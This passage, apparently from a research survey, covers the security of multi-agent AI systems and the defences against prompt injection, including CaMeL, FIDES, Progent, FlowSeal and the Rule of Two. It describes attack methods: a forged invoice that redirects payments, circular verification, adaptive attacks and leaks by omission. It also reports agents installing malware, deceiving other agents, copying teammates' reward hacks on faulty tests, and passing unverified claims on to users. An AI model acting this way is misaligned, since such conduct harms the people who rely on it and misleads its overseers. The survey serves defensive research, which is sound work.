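5. The coordinator tells the payment agent to pay $4,200 to the new account. This instruction arrives where a user's request would normally go, so the thief's number has the same standing as something the bookkeeper typed.

Every agent did its job, and the email contained no instructions. A planted instruction can take the same route, as it did in the few attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar failure without an attacker. One agent extracts the wrong customer number, and the next looks up the wrong person's account because it assumes someone has already checked the number.

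Under the usual label rules, the summary is as untrusted as the email it came from. For the receiving software to know this, three things have to travel with the text:

| What travels | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Origin | The body of an outside email, summarised by the mail agent |
| Label | Untrusted; the bookkeeper and the sender may read it |
| Delegated authority | From the bookkeeper: pay this supplier once, to the account on file |

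Ordinary code has to attach these, because a model that has read the thief's email might write "verified" in any field it controls.

Authority should also shrink, or at most stay the same, as agents pass it on. If *D* is the set of actions that each party may take for this task, then

*D*(payment agent) ⊆ *D*(coordinator) ⊆ *D*(bookkeeper's request)

This limit lets the payment agent accept the task but refuse the account number, because the bookkeeper only authorised a payment to the account on file. Without it, the agent would be a confused deputy, paying anyone on behalf of whoever influenced the coordinator.

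Asking the bookkeeper to approve the payment helps only if the approval screen shows what will happen. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the screen may show the first agent's stated intention but not that another agent will call the payment service.

### The same request from a user, a document and a colleague

A 2025 experiment appeared to show that models trust other agents more than they trust people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and tried to make them install malware. The request came directly in the conversation, in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. The table shows the share of models that installed the malware, as reported in the original paper and in a revised version.

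| Version | Models | Direct request | Retrieved document | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 18 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

The revised version tried six prompts by each route and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked, which explains the higher rates. Most of the original pattern also disappears, since documents are now the least effective route and direct requests and other agents differ by a single model. There is still some sign that models trust other agents more. One prompt worked on all 18 models when another agent sent it, but its overall success rate of 85.2% implies that it worked in only 28 of the 36 tests by the other two routes.

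Even the original result didn't isolate the effect of the sender. In the direct test, the researchers asked the agent to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. In the two-agent test, the receiving agent's standing instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The receiving agent therefore had less reason to be careful, whoever sent the request.

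Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models more limited tools. When the receiving agent could only test the connection to a network address, the attack through another agent failed, because the receiving agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. When it had a file-search tool that could also launch programs, the attack worked on all three models. A narrow tool therefore limits what another agent can get the receiving agent to do, but only if the tool has no broader abilities, such as launching programs.

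These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison on current ones. The nearest 2026 test concerns false claims rather than malware. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents arranged meetings for their owners, a professor and students. In one experiment, an agent falsely told another that an appointment in its owner's calendar had been cancelled. The deception worked in all runs when every agent ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20% or 30% of runs when one agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, depending on who deceived whom. That gap may overstate the difference between the models, because the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4.

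In some runs, the deceived agent noted that nobody had verified the cancellation and changed the calendar anyway. The models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest owner could get around this by presenting the false information to the agent as fact and letting the agent pass it on in good faith.

### Scoring messages and senders

If some agents may be compromised, the system could try to identify them by how they write. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, developed a method called A-Trust that scores every message before it is delivered:

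1. A separate model reads the message together with the task and the earlier messages.
2. Software measures how strongly each of the model's attention heads, components that weigh parts of the input, responds to the message.
3. Six small classifiers use these measurements to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
4. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the software drops the message. In doubtful cases about facts, it first consults a model with web search.

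The researchers tested this on groups of four agents answering physics questions, with one to three agents compromised. One attack intercepts and alters messages so that the group refuses to answer. The other rewrites an agent's standing instructions so that it makes subtle errors.

| Compromised agents | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, A-Trust | Wrong answers, no defence | Wrong answers, A-Trust |
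|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 94.6% | 23.5% | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 96.3% | 26.1% | 73.6% | 49.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 97.2% | 28.4% | 75.7% | 52.4% |

With no attack, the group got 39.6% of the questions wrong without A-Trust and 42.6% with it. A-Trust therefore prevented most of the errors that the second attack would have added. It still caught about three quarters of the malicious messages when three of the four agents were compromised.

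It would probably do much worse on the forged invoice. A summary that gives the thief's account number is relevant, clear and well written, and a web search can't confirm a company's bank details. The classifier for false statements was also the weakest of the six, and at the threshold the researchers chose for it, it flagged a third of acceptable messages.

He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But the malicious agents in the test attacked constantly. At the detection rates for one compromised agent, an agent that lied in half its messages would have about 45% of them flagged and would rarely be removed. He and colleagues argue that the message filter would still catch attackers who behave well at first, but they didn't test this.

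A deeper problem with reputation scores is that a perfectly reliable agent can still pass on a lie. The mail agent might accurately summarise 500 genuine invoices and then the forged one. It has earned its good record, but that record is no evidence that the thief's email is genuine.

Nguyen and colleagues include reputation anchoring and circular verification in their list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. An AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates and an expert reviewed them, so the list covers possible failures rather than observed ones. The invoice example shows how circular verification could happen. The mail agent saves the new account number in the team's shared notes. The coordinator asks a records agent to confirm the number, and the records agent finds it in those notes. The payment agent then sees two agents confirm a number that came from a single email.

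Agreement between agents adds confidence only if they relied on different evidence. If three agents check a false claim against separate sources, and each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing it, all three pass it 0.1% of the time. If all three rely on the same email, the chance is still 10%. This is another reason to keep each message's origin attached to it, so that ordinary code can count sources instead of agents.

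### Bad influence without an attacker

Agents also lead one another to misbehave when nobody is attacking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests.

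These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, taken from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

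The record contained no order to cheat and no false statement about the task, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing. The "accepted" mark was also accurate. It meant only that the code had passed the tests, but agents often cited it in their reasoning as permission.

An agent that sees a cheat learns how to pass a test it can't pass honestly, which may explain part of the effect regardless of whether the agent trusts its colleagues. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without naming a source, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to a successful teammate made no further difference.

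A label that a model merely reads is much weaker than one that ordinary code enforces. Vaid added a header to the record, telling agents that the record described what their teammates had done and was for information only. This reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 only from 86% to 80%.

Limiting what passes between agents looks more promising. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't.

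Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Claude model, and cites another 2026 study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to office work.

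Teams can also check less than a single agent would. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's program than with the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

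The team members tended to work only on their assigned parts. They tested the complete program less often, found fewer dangerous failures, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task less well.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to concentrate on safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. Approval from another agent is weak evidence that anyone has checked the finished work. In the invoice example, the payment agent might assume that the mail agent had checked the account number, while the mail agent assumed that the payment agent would check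 it.

Unchecked claims can also reach the user. Before publishing its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the section on the model's behaviour with the company's internal discussions. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5, when it directs other agents, can relay their claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it plans to study such settings, but it did not publish how often this happens. This matters for any safeguard that relies on the user's approval. If the coordinator tells the bookkeeper that the new account number has been verified, the bookkeeper has little reason to call and check it.

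### Colleagues, strangers and signatures

Within one organisation, a single operator controls the software between the agents. The operator can attach the origin, label and authority to every message, and block consequential actions based on messages that lack them. It also knows what tools each agent has and can shut down one that misbehaves. These controls don't ensure that the agents' claims are true. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, so a text that fools the mail agent may well fool the coordinator.

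An agent on the open web runs on software that the receiving agent's operator can't inspect. If it marks a message "trusted", that is an unverified claim, and the receiving software should replace the mark with its own untrusted label. The message should also carry no authority beyond what the user has granted. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, an instructor's agent may be entitled to change a course deadline while a student's agent is not, even if they send identical messages.

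A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed exactly this text. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the tests by He and colleagues, signatures would expose the attack that altered messages in transit, provided the attacker didn't have the key. They wouldn't expose the attack that rewrote an agent's standing instructions, because the compromised agent would sign its faulty messages with its own key.

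A signature doesn't show who owns the key, so the receiver has to learn that from a reliable directory or an earlier exchange. An attacker can also resend an old signed request for payment unless each message has a serial number or an expiry date. Permission to act needs a separate grant, signed by someone entitled to give it. A signature also doesn't show that a message is true. In Chugh and colleagues' experiment, the agent that passed on the false cancellation was who it appeared to be.

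One person can also control many genuine identities. In another of their experiments, an adversary had several students' agents each ask about the professor's availability on a different weekday, then combined the answers into the professor's weekly calendar. The attack succeeded in some runs. Each request looked harmless, so a check on individual senders would have missed it. To detect it, the software would have to track what it had told all outsiders combined.

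Keeping each outsider's conversation separate can prevent some leaks, but it makes joint work harder. The professor's agent, running on Opus 4.8, had to arrange a meeting with seven teaching assistants. It failed in every run when it kept the conversations separate, because it couldn't combine the replies. With one shared memory, it succeeded in 90% of runs. But in a similar task with private meetings, the shared memory led it to send students updates about meetings that didn't involve them.

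A signature is most useful for the invoice if the company and the supplier agree in advance what it authorises. The bookkeeper could confirm the supplier's key by telephone and allow the supplier's agent to state amounts up to a fixed limit. A signed message announcing a new bank account would still need another call, because the agent would still produce valid signatures if it were hijacked.

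## Do defences outside the model hold against informed attackers, and what do they cost?

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks, but none was a system like CaMeL, FIDES or Progent, in which ordinary code allows or blocks each action. Instructions in an email can't override that code. However, most of the published results for these systems come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the older defences also did well on fixed attacks before adaptive ones broke them.

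### Adaptive attacks on rules enforced by code

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) makes this complaint about the whole class of defences. It uses published descriptions to compare seven systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, but attacks only Progent. In that test, the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and faced 160 attack cases from three of AgentDojo's workplaces, each run three times.

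Code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model proposes changes to them as the agent reads. In the adaptive attack, an attacker who knew how Progent works tried to get that model to permit the harmful action.

| Workplace | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
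| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, and the last two columns differ by one or two cases out of 160. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tested one kind of attack on one weak model, and their company builds security tools of this type. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

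Ma and colleagues tested more systems with AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds. The model has information about what kinds of defence exist but not which one it faces, and its only feedback is each version's success rate. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and the figure after it is AutoDojo's.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | GPT-5.4-mini, tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini, attack success |
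|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% → 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% → 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% → 0% | 52.6% | 1.8% → 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% → 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% → 1.8% |

For comparison, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Of the four systems in the table, DRIFT, which relies on a language model's judgement while the agent runs, weakened the most. CaMeL's few failures were all in travel tasks.

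These rates understate what a determined attacker could do, because the attacks were limited to six rounds, and Ma and colleagues developed those on Progent and DRIFT against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test.

*AgentSys* (2026) reports a test in which the attackers knew the defence. The system keeps untrusted text away from the main agent and passes data back in fixed formats, so the attackers targeted that channel. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43% with a handwritten attack and to 2.06% with an automated search. The rate for an undefended agent was 30.66%.

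*INFUSE* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. It adapted CaMeL and Progent to command-line agents and tested them across five models. Neither adaptation made a measurable difference to security, while a defence inside the model did. The researchers had replaced CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model with a simpler gate that checked commands against the user's request, and they limit their conclusion to their own versions. Command lines are also hard to write rules for, since one general command can do almost anything. Still, a company that borrows CaMeL's idea without its full design may get little of its protection.

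### Three kinds of failure

An attack success rate combines failures that need different fixes. Suppose the bookkeeper's company wants its assistant to pay suppliers no more than $5,000, and only to the account on file.

| What fails | Example | Does a formal guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcement | The rule is right, but the payment tool skips the check | Partly |
| The policy | The rule limits the amount but allows any account | No |
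| The data | A forged invoice asks for $4,900 instead of $4,200, and the company overpays its real supplier | No |

Enforcement can fail because of a bug, a missing label or a route that nobody thought to check. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES as deployed treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label removes the protection. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who contributes to the software security organisation OWASP. Fogel described attacks in which the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

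He also described policies that were too loose. Some companies' lists of approved commands already included the commands the attack needed, which made the attacker's job easier.

FIDES's perfect score on AgentDojo also depends on what its policy allows. With the checks on, the benchmark recorded three successful attacks against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues checked these by hand and judged that none were real. In some cases the code had blocked the action, but the benchmark still counted the attack as a success. In others the attack had only changed some text, or had got the agent to do something the policy permitted, such as posting a Slack message without a link. The perfect score therefore means that no attack broke the policy, not that no attack had any effect.

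An attack that uses false data can succeed even when the code and the policy both work as intended. AutoDojo arrived at this kind of attack by itself. It got a payment past PIGuard by writing a bill with "updated" account details and no instructions to the agent, and the agent paid it. In the same banking tasks, no attack succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE, because both check where an account number came from. A stricter policy can therefore let code catch some false data, but the inflated invoice in the table would still get through.

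A formal guarantee means that no action will violate the policy if the labels are correct and the software matches the mathematical description. Even then, FIDES's proof does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of actions, and no proof of this kind shows that a policy is strict enough or that an invoice is genuine.

### Leaks to people who simply ask

An attacker may not need to plant anything. The September 2026 paper *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* studies agents that hold private records and answer messages from other people. In its main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it.

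The strongest earlier defence was a long prompt that told the agent to get the owner's consent whenever someone requested private information. The prompt works only if the agent recognises such requests, and the researchers devised three ways to prevent that. They also built a defence, FlowSeal. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Approach | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
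| Presenting the disclosure as joint work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Getting the agent to reveal facts by what it leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request and the disclosure between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner. Ordinary code intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share, whether or not the agent has noticed a privacy problem. If the recipient has no permission, a separate language model decides whether the text may go out. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the rate of leaks by omission was 34.7% with a defence that only advised the agent and zero with FlowSeal.

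Much of this protection comes from the language model that does the checking. When the researchers made the checker approve everything, leaks in the joint-work test rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they made it block everything, leaks stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. FlowSeal's formal guarantee does not cover the checker's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that rephrased facts can get past the checker. They designed their three attack methods to fool the older defences rather than this checker.

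FlowSeal also withholds too many records. In tests where the owner would have consented to sharing, it released only 32.7% of records, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences, largely because its agent asked for consent less often.

In FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, ordinary code checks the labels on each tool call against the policy and stops any call that fails. This contradicts the paper's reason for dismissing FIDES as an alternative, which is that the model performs all of the policy enforcement. The model does decide which hidden texts to open, but the conversation's label then becomes stricter automatically. If Emily isn't a permitted reader of the diagnosis, the confidentiality policy would block the agent from writing it on a page she can read, however she worded her request.

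A better objection is that FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, and a policy that checks only for trust lets a trusted conversation send out confidential data. If a company's software passed Emily's messages to the agent as if they came from the user, she would gain the user's authority. The agent can also leak a fact it never writes, because its deletions can reveal it. This is close to the gap that FIDES's designers accepted, and FIDES would catch it only if its policy treated a deletion as a message to everyone who can see the page. Nobody knows how FIDES would have done in these tests, since the researchers couldn't connect it to their benchmark.

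### What the protection costs

Most of these systems reduce the work an agent gets done, by widely varying amounts. In the AutoDojo tests, Progent lowered the utility of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini by less than four percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by 40 and 25 points respectively. Results also depend on the tasks, and Progent was nearly useless on AgentDyn's more open-ended ones. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of those tasks, close to the 46.7% it completed undefended, and AutoDojo's success rate fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. This is the best sign so far that a defence of this kind can preserve most of an agent's utility on flexible tasks, but ROPE comes from an overlapping team, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's utility by about 12 points.

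The checks also take time and money. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and then reconsidered it after tool calls. FlowSeal increased the cost of a run by 18% and the delay by 37%.

Someone also has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because each group of applications would have needed its own extensive policies. No paper here reports how many hours this work takes, so it is easy to overlook when comparing defences.

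### Counting approvals

When a policy can't show that an action is safe, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of refusing. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparisons between defended and undefended agents are therefore unfair. Researchers typically test the defended agent with no approvals allowed, while the undefended agent may do anything. In a real product, many of the undefended agent's actions would need a person's approval.

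They define autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while staying secure. In practice they compute two related figures. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of tool calls in task *i* that the policy can't clear. For *n* tasks,

approval load = the sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks

completion at *k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

Completion at zero is the share of tasks the agent finishes entirely on its own.

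Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, tells the planner what the labels and policies are so that it can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. The planner must explain why it needs to open a hidden text before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

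These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, while the agent that always asks needed about three for every four. Prudentia also needed a capable model. With the older GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and had three times the approval load. On that model, it cost four to ten times as much as the simple agent with labels, though still less than seven cents a task.

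The approval load counts all approvals equally, which favours endorsement. Wrongly approving one payment loses the company that payment, but if the bookkeeper endorses an email containing a planted order, the agent can act on the order without asking again. The comparison also assumes that the alternative is an agent that always asks. Some products, such as Claude Cowork in auto mode, already let a classifier decide, and would have a low approval load without any formal guarantee.

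Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that plants text in posts and bug reports on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed tasks at least as often as the undefended agent.

WASP suits this design, however, because its tasks only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read what strangers wrote. The result also depends on the researchers' careful labelling. They marked everything site users wrote as untrusted and hid it, and marked the sites' own buttons as trusted. FIDES, whose code enforces Prudentia's policies, did badly on the same benchmark when PACE's developers set it up.

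### Do people read what they approve?

One argument for fewer approvals is that people stop reading requests when there are too many. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on fatigue with security decisions and on the acceptance of automated alerts in medicine. This research makes approval fatigue plausible for AI agents but doesn't show how large the effect is, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test it with users.

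Instead, they assumed that a person would stop every malicious action that reached an approval screen. In Progent's main test, Shi and colleagues assumed the opposite and approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Real users presumably catch some harmful requests and approve others. Showing them fewer harmless requests improves security only to the extent that it makes them more attentive. An experiment could measure this effect by occasionally including a harmful request among 7 or 52 harmless ones.

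In Prudentia, code decides when to ask the user, so an attacker can't suppress the question. But the attacker may have written some of the text the user sees, so even an attentive user can be deceived. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data on the screen, but leave the screen's design to later work. For the changed account number, the screen would have to show the bookkeeper that the number came from an outside email and differs from the one on file.

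### Better models or guarantees?

Some evidence suggests that better models could make most of these external defences unnecessary. When Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, ran without any defence, 0.3% of AgentDojo's standard attacks and 1.8% of AutoDojo's succeeded. Adding CaMeL reduced the number of successful AutoDojo attacks from seven to two out of 389 (0.5%), but the agent completed only 23 of its 57 tasks instead of 40, a trade few companies would accept for routine work.

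Models are also quickly getting better at resisting prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier, and gives this as a reason to concentrate on other threats. Better training needs no labels or policies, and it can help with tasks nobody has written a rule for.

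The first argument for guarantees is that such figures change quickly when the attacker improves, as they did for Claude Opus 5 when Gray Swan built a stronger coding attacker. Fogel argues that the problem is architectural, because a model can't reliably enforce a boundary between its instructions and a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

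CaMeL's results on AgentDojo's banking tasks are the best evidence that protection can be independent of the model. AutoDojo hijacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 67.4% of the banking cases, but with CaMeL it succeeded in none, either on that model or on the other four. A company with such a policy can switch to a cheaper model, or face a cleverer attacker, and keep the same guarantee. The policy also limits the damage when a model misunderstands its instructions with no attacker involved.

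Better models and outside checks can be used together. With a better model, an agent can complete more tasks under outside checks without needing approval. In Prudentia, the share of tasks completed this way rose from 42.5% with GPT-4o to 72.7% with GPT-5. Outside checks matter most for the few actions where even one successful attack in a thousand attempts would be too many. For example, a good model might well flag a change in a supplier's account number to the bookkeeper, but a policy that allows payments only to the account on file stops the payment even if the model misses the change.

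## What should differ between a sandbox, an intranet and the open web?

Restricting payments to the account on file protects one kind of action, but the operator still has to decide what else the agent may read, reach and change in each setting. Two rules of thumb help with this. Both are based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and depend only on which capabilities an agent has at the same time.

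### Two rules for combining capabilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The planted text tells the agent what to take and where to send it, so the theft works only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. An assistant that reads and sends email meets all three conditions. The route for sending data out can be easy to overlook. In EchoLeak it was an image request, and even a link offered to the user can carry stolen data in its address.

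Willison's rule covers only the theft of data, and a thief who changes an account number gets the money without any private data leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state, for instance by paying or deleting, or communicates externally

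An agent that needs all three must not work on its own, so a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide "another reliable means of validation". The count starts again when the agent begins a new session with an empty conversation. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

The three settings start with different properties, which determines what an operator can sensibly remove.

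| Setting | What comes with it | What the operator can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | A, and nearly always C, since every page request sends something out | B, by withholding logins and company data |
| Intranet | B, and usually A through mail and forms | C, by restricting actions and recipients, or A, by filtering inputs by author |
| Sandbox | A, through packages and copied files | B and C, by leaving out passwords and cutting the network |

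Meta's examples fit this pattern. A web research assistant runs in a browser without logins. An internal coding agent that can change production systems reads only material from approved authors. A travel assistant with access to its user's private details needs the user's approval before it books or pays, and can't open web addresses it wrote itself.

The invoice assistant needs all three properties on the intranet, because it reads outsiders' emails, has access to the company's money and makes payments. Meta lists ordinary software checks among its preferred ways to satisfy the rule, so comparing the account number with the supplier file would probably count as validation.

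### Where the rules fall short

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule but objected that its diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

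The reply makes the rule consistent, but the operator now has to work out which systems matter, and that can change after the session ends. The container in which an agent writes code may be unimportant, but a backdoor in that code, like the one a player requested for the game bot, starts to matter once someone runs the program, and a rule about sessions doesn't cover that later use.

An agent with A and B but no C can still mislead its user. An assistant that is only allowed to read and report can tell the bookkeeper that the supplier has a new account, and the bookkeeper may then send the money to the thief. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent.

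The rule also prevents some useful work, a drawback the Frontier Model Forum warns about for limits on an agent's scope in general. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as agents that run in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### How well do people supervise?

Meta's exception for supervised agents depends on the supervisor catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how often people do. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports the idea that frequent requests wear people out. But even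 early on, most testers approved the command, so asking less often would not be enough.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's bookkeeper. Real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may check a whole plan more carefully than a single command, or they may have more opinions about plans.

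Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring both checks would have blocked 943, only six more. In a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in late October began doing the same in most of its other apps.

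The 720 attempts used attacks developed against an older model, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the researcher Johann Rehberger published less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three of five and four of five, respectively. Those samples are tiny, but they rule out a near-zero success rate for that attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

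### Closing the way out

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Elevated Risk labels and Lockdown Mode, which removes most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that, as of December 2026, disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no request to an attacker's server. Planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In Meta's terms, the setting still allows untrusted inputs (A) and access to sensitive systems or private data (B), but restricts changing state or communicating externally (C).

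The protection has gaps that a user could easily miss. Users can turn it off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see an action's effects. Writing to a trusted app is a medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, but a high risk if an attacker might see it.

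In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison praises Lockdown Mode because it doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, which an attacker could subvert. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

OpenAI's Elevated Risk label warns users about features with risks, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. It doesn't restrict those features. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, they also fall outside the company's standard warranties. OpenAI plans to remove a label once safeguards have improved enough, but network access in Codex still carries one. The label also covered the Atlas browser, which OpenAI scheduled to stop working in August 2026 after moving its agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex.

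Codex itself is more restricted by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version separates secrets from untrusted text:

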